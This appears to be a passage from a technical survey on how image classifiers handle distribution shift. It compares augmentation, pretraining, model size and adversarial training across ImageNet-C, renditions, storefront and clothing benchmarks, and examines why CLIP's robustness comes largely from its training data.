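Adversarial training has the smallest gap in the table but also the highest error on renditions. Ranking the methods by gap would put it above DeepAugment with AugMix, whose error on renditions is 15.4 points lower.

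### Artificial corruptions and real blur

All four remedies helped on ImageNet-C. The usual measure is mean corruption error, which scales a network's errors against those of AlexNet, an older network. Lower scores are better, and a score above 100 is worse than AlexNet's. The ResNet-50 scored 76.7. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this fell to 70.0 with CBAM, 69.3 for the ResNet-152, 65.8 with ImageNet-21K pretraining and 53.6 with DeepAugment and AugMix, neither of which uses any of the ImageNet-C corruptions. Adversarial training raised the score to 94.0.

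Pretraining therefore helps substantially on corruptions but very little on renditions, even though the network and the ID task are the same in both tests.

The four remedies also helped on Real Blurry Images. Error fell from 58.7% with the baseline ResNet-50 to 56.5% with CBAM, 54.8% with pretraining, 54.3% with the ResNet-152 and 51.7% with DeepAugment and AugMix. The methods ranked in nearly the same order as on artificial blur, which supports using ImageNet-C to predict which methods will help with real blur.

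Results on artificial blur were a poor guide to the size of the benefit on real blur. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the average error on four kinds of artificial blur from 65% to 45%, but it cut the error on real blur by only 7 points. The real-blur dataset has only 1,000 images, so sampling error alone is about 1.6 points for each error rate, and the order of methods that differ by a few tenths of a point means little.

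### Storefronts

Hendrycks and colleagues could keep each copy of the storefront data for only 30 days, so they tested augmentations but none of the other three remedies. They were also unable to release the images, which makes these results hard for others to check. The error rates, in per cent, were:

| Test images | ResNet-50 alone | With AugMix | With speckle noise | With DeepAugment | With Style Transfer |
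|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as training | 27.2 | 26.6 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 29.9 |
| From 2018 | 28.3 | 27.7 | 29.5 | 31.3 | 31.2 |
| From 2017 | 27.7 | 26.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| Old camera | 28.6 | 28.0 | 29.5 | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| France | 56.7 | 55.4 | 57.4 | 59.1 | 59.3 |

Images from the older camera and the earlier years raised the ResNet-50's error by at most 1.4 points, so no method had much to correct. Hendrycks and colleagues found no obvious visual signs of camera or year in the images. On images from France, the error roughly doubled regardless of the augmentation.

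Style Transfer and DeepAugment each cut error on renditions by more than 5 points, but they raised error on the French storefronts by 2.6 and 2.4 points respectively. AugMix lowered it by 1.3 points, a small gain compared with the 29.5 points of accuracy that the ResNet-50 lost there.

Style Transfer and DeepAugment also raised the error on storefronts from the training countries, by 2.7 and 3.3 points respectively, about as much as in France or slightly more. They seem to have made the network worse at recognising businesses in general. The gap between the error in France and the error in the training countries does not show this decline, because DeepAugment's gap is 28.6 points, slightly smaller than the baseline's.

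Some of the extra error in France may also come from the French images being harder, a possibility that Koh and colleagues checked in the case of wheat. The study does not include a network trained on French storefronts, which would be needed to settle this.

### Clothing photographs

For clothing, Hendrycks and colleagues used mean average precision, a score for tasks with several labels per image, where higher is better. The ResNet-50 scored 77.6 in distribution and averaged 55.1 over the eight shifted test sets. ImageNet-21K pretraining raised both scores by 3.2 points, to 80.8 and 58.3, so the gap between them stayed at 22.5 points.

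The ResNet-152 scored 80.0 on ID images and 57.1 on shifted ones, and AugMix scored 80.4 and 57.3. Self-attention changed neither score by more than 0.2 points. None of the methods did much better on the shifted images than expected from its ID score, and Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that ID performance seemed to be all that mattered on this dataset.

That verdict is reasonable if robustness means a smaller gap, but a shop that wants to tag its photographs would still prefer the pretrained network because it gains 3.2 points on shifted clothing images. This holds even if the gain comes entirely from better recognition of clothes.

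The gain from pretraining also varied widely across the eight shifts. Pretraining raised the score on clothes that nobody was wearing from 50.5 to 63.0, and this test set accounts for almost half of the average gain. On small garments, the hardest test set, the score rose only from 39.4 to 40.0. Unworn clothing is one of two viewpoint tests, and there is some doubt about their results because the published table labels the other "Side/Back", which is the training viewpoint according to the text.

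Random Erasure targets one particular shift, objects that block the view, by deleting rectangles from training images. It raised the score on heavily hidden garments from 41.2 to 42.6, but Style Transfer, which does not imitate blocked views, raised it to 43.2.

The type of task may explain part of the weak result on clothing. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a dissertation by one of the study's authors, concludes that almost all earlier robustness techniques failed to generalize to tasks with several labels per image. If the task does matter, the failure on DeepFashion Remixed cannot be attributed to viewpoint, size or zoom alone, because the dataset differs from ImageNet-R in task as well as in shift.

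### The plus-and-minus table

Hendrycks and colleagues condense all this into a table of pluses and minuses, which they call highly simplified. The fuller version in their supplement adds the storefronts and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. With the symbols put into words, it reads:

| Remedy | Artificial corruptions | Real blur | ImageNet-A | Renditions | Clothing | Storefronts |
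|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Helped | Helped | Helped | Helped | Not shown to help | Not tested |
| Self-attention | Helped | Helped | Helped | Not shown to help | Not shown to help | Not tested |
| Diverse augmentation | Helped | Helped | Not shown to help | Helped | Not shown to help | Not shown to help |
| Pretraining | Helped | Helped | Helped | Not shown to help | Not shown to help | Not tested |

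A minus in the original table means that there is a lack of evidence that the remedy helps, or that there is evidence against it. It does not necessarily mean that the remedy did harm. Pretraining has a minus for clothing although it gave the highest OOD score there, and augmentation has a minus for storefronts, where AugMix helped a little and two other methods made results worse.

The storefront cells for larger models and pretraining are empty, so the study has no evidence about how either would have performed under the country shift, the one on which error doubled. Larger models are therefore not clearly the safest choice, even though they have a plus on every other dataset except clothing.

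On ImageNet-A, pretraining helped more than augmentation, the reverse of the result on renditions. The ResNet-50 classified 2.2% of these images correctly. ImageNet-21K pretraining raised this to 11.4%, while DeepAugment with AugMix reached only 3.9%. The comparison is complicated by the dataset's construction, which kept only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level small gains on ImageNet come with large gains on ImageNet-A. A plus in this column may therefore partly reflect the choice of a ResNet-50 as the filter.

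### The dispute over artificial and natural shifts

Hendrycks and colleagues presented their results on renditions as clear evidence against Taori and colleagues' conclusion about synthetic and natural shifts. The two groups measured different things on mostly different images.

Taori and colleagues examined many networks that had a robustness method or extra training data. They asked whether the networks that coped well with artificial corruptions also had high effective robustness on natural shifts, meaning OOD accuracy beyond what their ID accuracy would predict. The correlation was 0.24 for ImageNetV2, a second ImageNet test set collected in much the same way as the original, and about zero for ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual scenes. It was higher for two sets of video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52.

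Hendrycks and colleagues instead compared a ResNet-50 with and without each method, which is better evidence of what a particular method does. A correlation across many networks combines adversarial training, augmentation and extra data, so it can be weak overall even if one kind of method transfers well.

In the final version of their paper, Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their collection, which tests this possibility. Across all the networks with a robustness method or extra data, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on renditions was 0.35. Among robustness methods other than adversarial training, it was 0.76. The ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on renditions, so the gain that Hendrycks and colleagues reported also appears on the measure that Taori and colleagues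 preferred. But DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

Each group was right about the images it had chosen, and the choice of measure explains little of the disagreement. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published Taori and colleagues' study, made much the same point at the time, writing that the study's "natural" shifts were only a subset of those that exist. The reviewer suggested describing them as shifts to ImageNet-like images, as distinct from sketches, renditions or night-time scenes.

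The two groups also disagree about how much weight ImageNetV2 deserves. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that a statistical bias in its construction accounts for most of the drop in accuracy, and that correcting for it would shrink the drop from 11–14% to 3.6%. If that is right, a method has little room to show a benefit on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues reply in effect that people recognise the images in both test sets about equally well, so a good classifier should too. The dispute doesn't affect ObjectNet, where DeepAugment also failed to help.

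Synthetic training methods can improve accuracy on natural images. Augmentation helped on renditions and real blur, and sometimes even on the natural shifts that Taori and colleagues chose. For example, training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy on frames from YouTube videos by 6.3 points. Taori and colleagues' final wording, that there is "often little to no transfer", allows for such cases. Hendrycks and colleagues were arguing against a more absolute claim.

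The evidence does support the narrower claim that a good average score on artificial corruptions does not establish robustness to natural shifts in general. Taori and colleagues give the example of a network trained on images with altered colour saturation. When they changed the saturation of test images, it lost 1 point of accuracy, compared with 12 for an ordinary network. On their video test, however, it lost 18 points, compared with 19. The storefront results also support the claim, since DeepAugment raised the error in every storefront test despite being the best single augmentation on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

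Hendrycks and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they call them a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. Their evidence supports using ImageNet-C to predict robustness to real blur and, for augmentations, to renditions. They did not collect photographs of real snow, fog or sensor noise, so the link to those corruptions is plausible but untested in their study.

The effect of adversarial training is less settled than their results suggest. Their adversarially trained ResNet-50 did worse on renditions than the ordinary one, but Taori and colleagues found that another adversarially trained network, with extra layers to remove noise from its internal signals, beat its own baseline on renditions by 5.7 points. A single plus or minus for "adversarial training" would hide this difference. The broad families in the table could hide similar differences, since each is based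 on results from a handful of networks.

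## Data augmentation: when a transformation helps and when it harms

Augmentation teaches a network to ignore whatever the transformation changes. Instead of the plain average loss used in ERM, training with augmentation minimizes

(1/n) Σ E_t[ℓ(f(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ)]

where t is a randomly drawn transformation, such as a change of colour, and E_t is the average over many draws. The label yᵢ is the same for every t, so a network whose prediction changes with t will get some versions of the image wrong. It can lower the loss by making its predictions less sensitive to t.

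Data augmentation is useful if the transformation changes the same property as the distribution shift. A network that has learned through augmentation to ignore colour should cope better with a camera that renders colours differently. But it will also be worse at telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, because that label depends on colour.

Wiles and colleagues suggest that augmentation may also do harm by using up capacity. A network has a limited number of parameters, and learning to recognise altered images that never occur in use may take up some of them for no benefit. They did not test this explanation, but repeating the comparison with a larger network could do so. The harm should be smaller in the larger network if capacity is the problem, but about the same if the transformation removes information about the label.

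DeepAugment and Style Transfer helped on renditions but raised the error on storefronts, even in the training countries. This could be because distorting or repainting a photograph can make small lettering illegible, and the lettering on a shop often shows what kind of business it is.

### Testing one operation at a time

RandAugment's overall score can obscure which of its operations help and which harm. Wiles and colleagues therefore trained networks with one operation at a time, applied to randomly chosen images, and tested them under unseen data shift. No operation gave a strong gain on every dataset.

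Inversion, which turns an image into its negative, helped on dSprites and Shapes3D but hurt on MPI3D, SmallNORB and iWildCam. The difference between Shapes3D and MPI3D is the most surprising, because both require the network to recognise an object's shape in colours it has never seen. Knowing the label and the nuisance attribute would therefore not have been enough to predict the effect of inversion.

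Changing the colours helped on most datasets but hurt on Camelyon17, which is surprising because hospitals stain tissue differently. Changing them may have hurt because the stain also makes cell nuclei stand out from the surrounding tissue, so colour could help to identify a tumour as well as a hospital. These results come from plots of each operation's deviation from the average, which show the direction of the effects better than their practical importance.

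A mixture of augmentations that includes a harmful operation is not always harmful. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared ERM with and without augmentation on four datasets from WILDS, using crops and flips on Waterbirds and versions of RandAugment on the others. It also tested mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | With augmentation | With mixup |
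|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group (%) | 63.7 | 80.7 | 82.6 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy at a new hospital (%) | 70.8 | 82.0 | 91.8 |
| FMoW (land use in satellite images), accuracy in the worst world region (%) | 34.8 | 34.8 | 36.8 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 at new locations | 32.0 | 32.2 | 32.8 |

Augmentation helped substantially on Waterbirds and Camelyon17 but barely helped on the other two datasets, as expected if colour changes imitate a new tissue stain but not unfamiliar buildings or scenery.

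The two large gains call for some caution. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues drew equal numbers of training images from each group, which may account for part of the 17-point gain. On Camelyon17, results varied by about 7 points between runs, with or without RandAugment. Mixup's results there varied much less, but its advantage depended on the network. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, mixup reached 78.9% and RandAugment reached 85.5%.

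### Side effects on other attributes

An augmentation can also affect attributes that seem unrelated to it. For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had people compare all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with typical images of the same class and mark how they differed, choosing from 16 factors that included pose, background, colour, lighting and texture. The researchers then trained ResNet-50s that differed only in random seed and the strength of one augmentation.

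Colour jitter made the networks more robust to unusual colours and brightness but more sensitive to unusual poses. Blurring the training images also made them more sensitive to pose, but it helped with unusual textures, presumably because blur removes texture and forces the network to use other features. Random crops helped with pose and partly visible objects but made the networks less robust to unusual types within a class, such as a minivan among cars.

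The results do not show that colour jitter lowered accuracy on unusual poses, because Youbi Idrissi and colleagues measured robustness by an error ratio:

error ratio = (error rate on images with the factor) / (error rate on all images)

Suppose a network misclassifies 25% of all images and 20% of those with an unusual pose, a ratio of 0.80. If colour jitter cuts these error rates to 22% and 19%, the ratio rises to 0.86. Images with unusual poses now make up a larger share of the mistakes, even though the network misclassifies fewer of them. The study therefore supports a claim about which mistakes remain, and someone worried about pose would still need to check accuracy on those images. All the images also come from ImageNet's validation set, so the study measures variation within the distribution, not a shift away from it.

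### Noise, fog and the frequency account

For corruptions, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) proposed a more specific theory of which gains come with which losses in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Earlier work had found that training on noisy images makes networks more robust to noise but less robust to fog and low contrast. They suggested that the frequencies each corruption affects explain this difference.

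Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and describe its broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves describe edges and fine detail. If X is an image and C(X) its corrupted version, the high-frequency share of the corruption is

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

where H is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. Noise affects all frequencies about equally, so it has a large high-frequency share compared with natural images, which are mostly low-frequency. Fog and changes in contrast mainly affect low frequencies.

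According to the theory, adding noise to the training images makes fine detail unreliable, so the network learns to depend on low frequencies. Adversarial training has a similar effect. Both methods should therefore improve robustness to corruptions that disturb fine detail and reduce robustness to those that disturb the broad pattern.

Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption as ImageNet-C to small photographs from ten classes. They compared ordinary training with three alternatives: Gaussian noise, adversarial training and AutoAugment, from which they had removed the brightness and contrast operations because the test includes both. The accuracies, in per cent, include these:

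| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

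Training with noise raised accuracy by almost 25 points on shot noise but lowered it by 18 on fog and 25 on low contrast. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, where noise training raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6% but lowered it on fog from 57.2% to 47.4%.

Averages hide these trade-offs, and a method can improve one average while worsening another. Adversarial training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 3.7 points. But its mean corruption error, which here measures error on each corruption relative to the ordinary network's, was 108, worse than the ordinary network's 100. The ordinary network makes few errors on fog, so the extra errors from adversarial training there count heavily.

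An experiment without noise or adversarial training provides better evidence for the role of frequency. Yin and colleagues put a filter in front of a network so that it received only low frequencies. On CIFAR-10-C, this raised accuracy on Gaussian blur from 72.7% to 89.3% and lowered it on fog from 90.0% to 81.9%. On ImageNet, a filter that removed the lowest frequencies raised accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and lowered it on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 39.8%.

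The theory works less well for low-frequency corruptions such as fog. To test whether low-frequency noise protects against fog, Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise that changes each frequency by the same typical amount as fog does. The network became more robust to low-frequency noise, but its accuracy on the actual fog corruption fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe.

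Yin and colleagues suggest that this happens because most of the information in natural images is in the low frequencies. A network can ignore fine detail with little harm, but if it ignores the broad pattern, it loses much of what identifies the object. Fog noise also matches only the strength of each frequency in fog, not the way those frequencies combine into a haze.

The balance between frequencies may also differ between applications. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. The exact trade-offs on CIFAR-10 are therefore a poor guide to those on, say, tissue images.

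AutoAugment shows that the trade-off can be avoided. It improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, with large gains on noise and low contrast, although its designers tuned it only for accuracy on uncorrupted images. Yin and colleagues took this as a reason to use more varied augmentations, but noted that AutoAugment still made the network less robust at some frequencies.

Later work sometimes summarises these findings too favourably. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on corruption robustness, cites Yin and colleagues among others for the claim that augmentation "consistently improves robustness". In Yin and colleagues' study, that is roughly true of AutoAugment but false of training with noise.

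### Similarity between training and test transformations

Yin and colleagues also trained networks on all the available corruptions except one and tested them on the one left out. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by 25.7 points on shot noise but by only 0.6 on fog. This could be because the training set still contained speckle noise, which looks much like shot noise, but nothing that looked much like fog.

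Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, developed a measure of how closely augmentations resemble a corruption. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine common operations, five geometric and four that change colours. They then tested whether a network did better on a corruption when its augmentations were more similar to that corruption.

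To compare transformations, they used the last hidden layer of a network trained with only standard augmentation. If f̂(x) is that layer's response to an image x, a transformation t has the average effect

f(t) = E_x[f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)]

Two transformations are similar if they move the response in a similar direction and by a similar amount. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

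MSD = min over a of ‖f(a) − E_c[f(c)]‖

where a ranges over 100,000 transformations drawn from the scheme and c over examples of the corruption. MSD stands for minimal sample distance.

The measure uses the distance to the closest transformation because a few similar training examples seem to be enough to keep error low. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training images had impulse noise. An average distance would have risen steadily as the share of impulse noise fell, even while the error stayed low.

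For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between a scheme's distance from the corruption and its error on it was above 0.6, so closer schemes generally did better. Some similarities are easy to overlook. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something like motion blur, so a scheme with sideways shifts helps against motion blur even if it contains no blur operation. Distance predicted error poorly for brightness, possibly because brightness already varies so much between ordinary images.

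This raises a problem for corruption benchmarks. Researchers usually remove from their augmentations any operation that also appears in the test, but a similar operation may remain. To find out how much this matters, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the severity so that the new test was about as hard as the old one for a network with standard augmentation. The error rates of a ResNet-50, in per cent, were:

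| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Style Transfer | 52.4 | 55.8 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good. On corruptions dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C, AugMix still beats standard augmentation by 5.3 points, while Patch Gaussian beats it by only 1.1. DeepAugment with AugMix is still the best combination, but its gain falls from 17.1 points to 9.4.

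Five networks whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation showed no such pattern. Three did better on the dissimilar corruptions than on ImageNet-C, one did about the same, and one did slightly worse. The new test is therefore unlikely to be simply harder.

The remaining gains are uneven. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on one of the new kinds of noise by 31 points, but on "inverse sparkles" by only about 2. A different choice of ten corruptions could therefore have given a different ranking. Mintun and colleagues recommend developing a method on one set of transformations and holding out a dissimilar set for the final test.

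Hendrycks et al. and Taori et al. disagree about whether robustness to artificial corruptions carries over to natural shifts. Similarity may also explain this disagreement, since Mintun et al. suggest that robustness carries over when the corruption and the shift look alike. They did not test this on natural images, and perceptual similarity is a less obvious guide when the shift changes the objects or the scene.

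Their results also help explain why broad mixtures do well. They found that adding many operations unlike a given corruption hurts performance on it much less than adding a few similar ones helps. A varied scheme is more likely to include something close to an unknown corruption, which fits the good average result for heuristic augmentation in the 2025 comparison by Jeon and colleagues. The noise training used by Yin and colleagues differs because it altered every training image in the same way, so the network gained little from continuing to use fine detail.

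### Adversarial training and spurious correlation

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can also make a network rely more on spurious features such as the background. Frequency does not explain this possible harm.

Their argument starts with a linear model that predicts Y from features X with weights θ. An adversary may change the features by δ, as long as the size of the change, ‖δ‖_p, is at most ε. The worst squared error the adversary can cause is

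max (Y − ⟨X + δ, θ⟩)² = (|Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q)², with 1/p + 1/q = 1

Adversarial training therefore has to keep ‖θ‖_q small as well as make the model's predictions accurate. The effect on the weights depends on how one measures the size of the change to the input.

Suppose that a core feature determines the label and a spurious feature always has the same value as the core feature in training. Weights of (1, 0), which use only the core feature, and (½, ½), which use both, give the same predictions on the training data. If adversarial changes to the input are limited in ℓ2 norm (the square root of the summed squared changes), then q = 2. The norm of the weights falls from 1 to about 0.71 when the model uses both features, so adversarial training favours using the spurious feature alongside the core one. If the changes are limited in ℓ∞ norm (the largest change to any single feature), then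 q = 1 and the norm of the weights is 1 in both cases, so using the spurious feature has no advantage.

That changes if the spurious feature has larger values. If they are twice as large, weights of (½, ¼) give the same predictions as (1, 0) but have an ℓ1 norm of 0.75 rather than 1, so ℓ∞ training favours the spurious feature too.

To see whether this happens in image networks, Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten with the ℓ2 norm and ten with the ℓ∞ norm. In one test, they pasted objects onto backgrounds from either images of the same class or random images. The drop in accuracy between the two shows how much a network depends on the background. This drop was larger than an ordinary network's in nine of the ten ℓ2 networks but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. In the most strongly trained ℓ2 ResNet-50, random backgrounds cut accuracy by a relative 18.9%, compared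 with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

Retraining only the last layer on Waterbirds gave similar results. The accuracy gap between birds on their usual background and birds on the opposite background was larger than the ordinary network's in all ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks. The evidence for a trade-off is therefore strong for ℓ2 training and weak for ℓ∞ training.

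Moayeri and colleagues also compared ImageNet-C with ObjectNet. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was a roughly constant fraction of ordinary ImageNet accuracy, but on ObjectNet that fraction was lower for adversarially trained networks. They attribute the difference to spurious features, because corruptions preserve the usual link between object and background, while ObjectNet breaks it. But ObjectNet also changes rotation and viewpoint, so its result alone cannot show that backgrounds are responsible.

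*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, January 2026) examines when the trade-off reverses. It analyses linear classifiers on artificial data with one core and one spurious feature, varying how often the spurious feature agrees with the label and how easily each feature separates the two classes. For the mathematics, the paper simplifies adversarial training to two stages: training one classifier, then training a second on the same data altered to mislead the first. It then checks the results with standard adversarial training, which alters the data at every step.

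Both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes lowered accuracy on balanced test data when the spurious correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to learn than the core one. ℓ∞ changes could raise accuracy when the correlation was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature was easier to learn. Wang and colleagues found no consistent gains in these cases with ℓ2 changes.

These results support the earlier trade-off for ℓ2 training and narrow it for ℓ∞ training, where they may help explain the mixed results on real networks. They are hard to apply to a real dataset because one would need to know whether birds are easier for a network to separate than their backgrounds, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to measure in real images.

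## Pretraining and architecture: what the model has already seen

Data augmentation prepares a network only for changes that someone can simulate. Pretraining on a large external dataset may prepare it for other changes, and there are two explanations of how.

Pretraining on a varied collection of images might improve robustness in two ways. First, it may teach the network better features. A network that has learned to tell thousands of objects apart may recognise a dog by its outline as well as its fur, and a drawing preserves the outline. Second, the collection may already contain the shifted cases. If it includes drawings of dogs, a test on such drawings is no longer out of distribution for the pretrained network, even if the task's own training set contains only photographs.

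Someone choosing a pretrained network needs to know whether its robustness comes from better features or from pretraining data that already included the shifted cases. Better features might help with a shift that nobody foresaw, such as images from next year's scanner, while coverage helps only with shifts represented in the pretraining data. High OOD accuracy could come from either. A more direct test is to remove the shifted cases from the pretraining data and retrain with the same number of images and the same method. If better features are responsible, most of the gain should remain.

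### The Instagram network

Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on about a billion Instagram images, with users' hashtags as labels, then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Its error on renditions was 24.2%, compared with 57.5% for one trained without the Instagram images. No augmentation they tested came close to this 33.3-point reduction.

ImageNet-21K pretraining, by contrast, had barely helped a ResNet-50. Instagram, unlike ImageNet, is full of renditions, and Hendrycks and colleagues attributed the gain from Instagram pretraining to this difference. That is plausible, but the Instagram collection also has about 70 times as many images as ImageNet-21K. Without a network trained only on Instagram photographs, with the renditions removed, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the content of the images and how much from their number.

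Coverage in the pretraining data helps someone who needs to recognise drawings, but it gives little reason to expect a similar gain on images of lymph-node tissue, for example, which are rare on Instagram.

### Why CLIP is robust

The same question arose on a larger scale with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web. CLIP is trained with a contrastive loss, which makes an image's representation similar to that of its own caption and different from those of other captions. To classify a new image, CLIP compares it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples from the task.

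Most ImageNet networks lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, the second ImageNet test set, while CLIP loses about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of this difference: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions used in training, the texts used in testing, and the contrastive loss. They compared networks by effective robustness, a measure proposed by Taori and colleagues.

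"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested the effect of training on captions by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. It compared a network trained on these images and their text by CLIP's method with one trained on the same images and the usual class labels. Both networks followed the same relation between ID and OOD accuracy on most of the natural shifts, so CLIP's training method gave no extra robustness on those shifts when the images were the same. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

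Even with the best captions, these networks reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, which leaves some doubt about whether the result holds for stronger ones. A second experiment by Fang and colleagues makes it more convincing. They took YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training produces robust networks, and used almost no language in training. They pretrained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same image, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. This network had similar effective robustness to CLIP, with 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP.

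Changing the test-time texts sometimes raised effective robustness, but only by making the classifier less accurate overall. Three contrastive methods trained on ImageNet images without captions showed little or no effective robustness. For the effect of dataset size, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier work, including that of Taori and colleagues, in which training on a random subset of a dataset lowered accuracy without changing effective robustness. ID and OOD accuracy rise together, so more images from the same source can still reduce errors on shifted data.

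That leaves the distribution of the training images as the main cause. Captions helped indirectly, by making it possible to train on varied images that nobody had sorted into classes. But it is still unclear whether the distribution helps because more varied photographs teach better features or because the web contains the test cases.

### Removing renditions from the training data

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, began to separate the two. They used a deduplicated set of about 200 million images from LAION, an open collection of captioned web images. One of their tests was ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet objects. They found that the original LAION collection contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of these drawings, while the ImageNet training set contained near-duplicates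 of only 0.04%.

They measured the similarity s between two images by comparing their representations in a trained CLIP network. For each test drawing t, they removed every LAION image x for which

s(t, x) > max over ImageNet training images z of s(t, z)

This step removed 8.3 million images, after which no test drawing had a closer match in LAION than in ImageNet. A CLIP network trained on the remaining images scored 44.8% on the drawings, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet network with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to score about 14%, so the result seemed to support the explanation that CLIP had learned better features.

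The rule removed a drawing of a dog if it was too similar to a test drawing of a dog, but it kept many other drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged that CLIP might combine photographs of dogs with drawings of cats to recognise drawings of dogs.

A year later, some of the same researchers removed renditions as a whole style (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, depending largely on whether fine texture was present, and used 13,000 of these to train classifiers that sorted the rest of the collection. At least 7.9% of LAION images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The 2023 dataset still contained at least 6.4%, even though close matches to six test sets had been removed.

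For a network trained on LAION, then, renditions are closer to a low-data drift than to a missing style. The researchers trained CLIP from scratch on three sets of 57 million images and tested it on benchmarks from which they had removed images of the wrong style. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
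| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison, because the random sample also contains many ambiguous images, such as collages, which the photographs-only set leaves out. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and hardly changed accuracy on photographs. Most of CLIP's success on renditions therefore comes from having renditions in its training data.

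Better features still help. Networks trained on more photographs needed fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which all consist of natural images, the photographs-only network had about the same effective robustness as one trained on full LAION, so CLIP does not need renditions to cope with those shifts. It may cope because of better features or because the web has plenty of photographs from odd angles. Nobody removed those photographs, so the cause is unknown.

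The loss on renditions was proportionally about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to persist with larger sets, though the largest one they tested was about a seventh the size of OpenAI's.

### Different pretrained networks for different tasks

Many users fine-tune a pretrained network and add augmentation, so the combined effect of these steps matters more to them than the effect of each alone. Liu and colleagues compared seven pretrained networks in this way, training 1,330 models on five datasets. Four come from WILDS. The fifth, DomainNet, contains images in six styles, such as photographs, paintings and clip art, and they held out each style in turn for testing.

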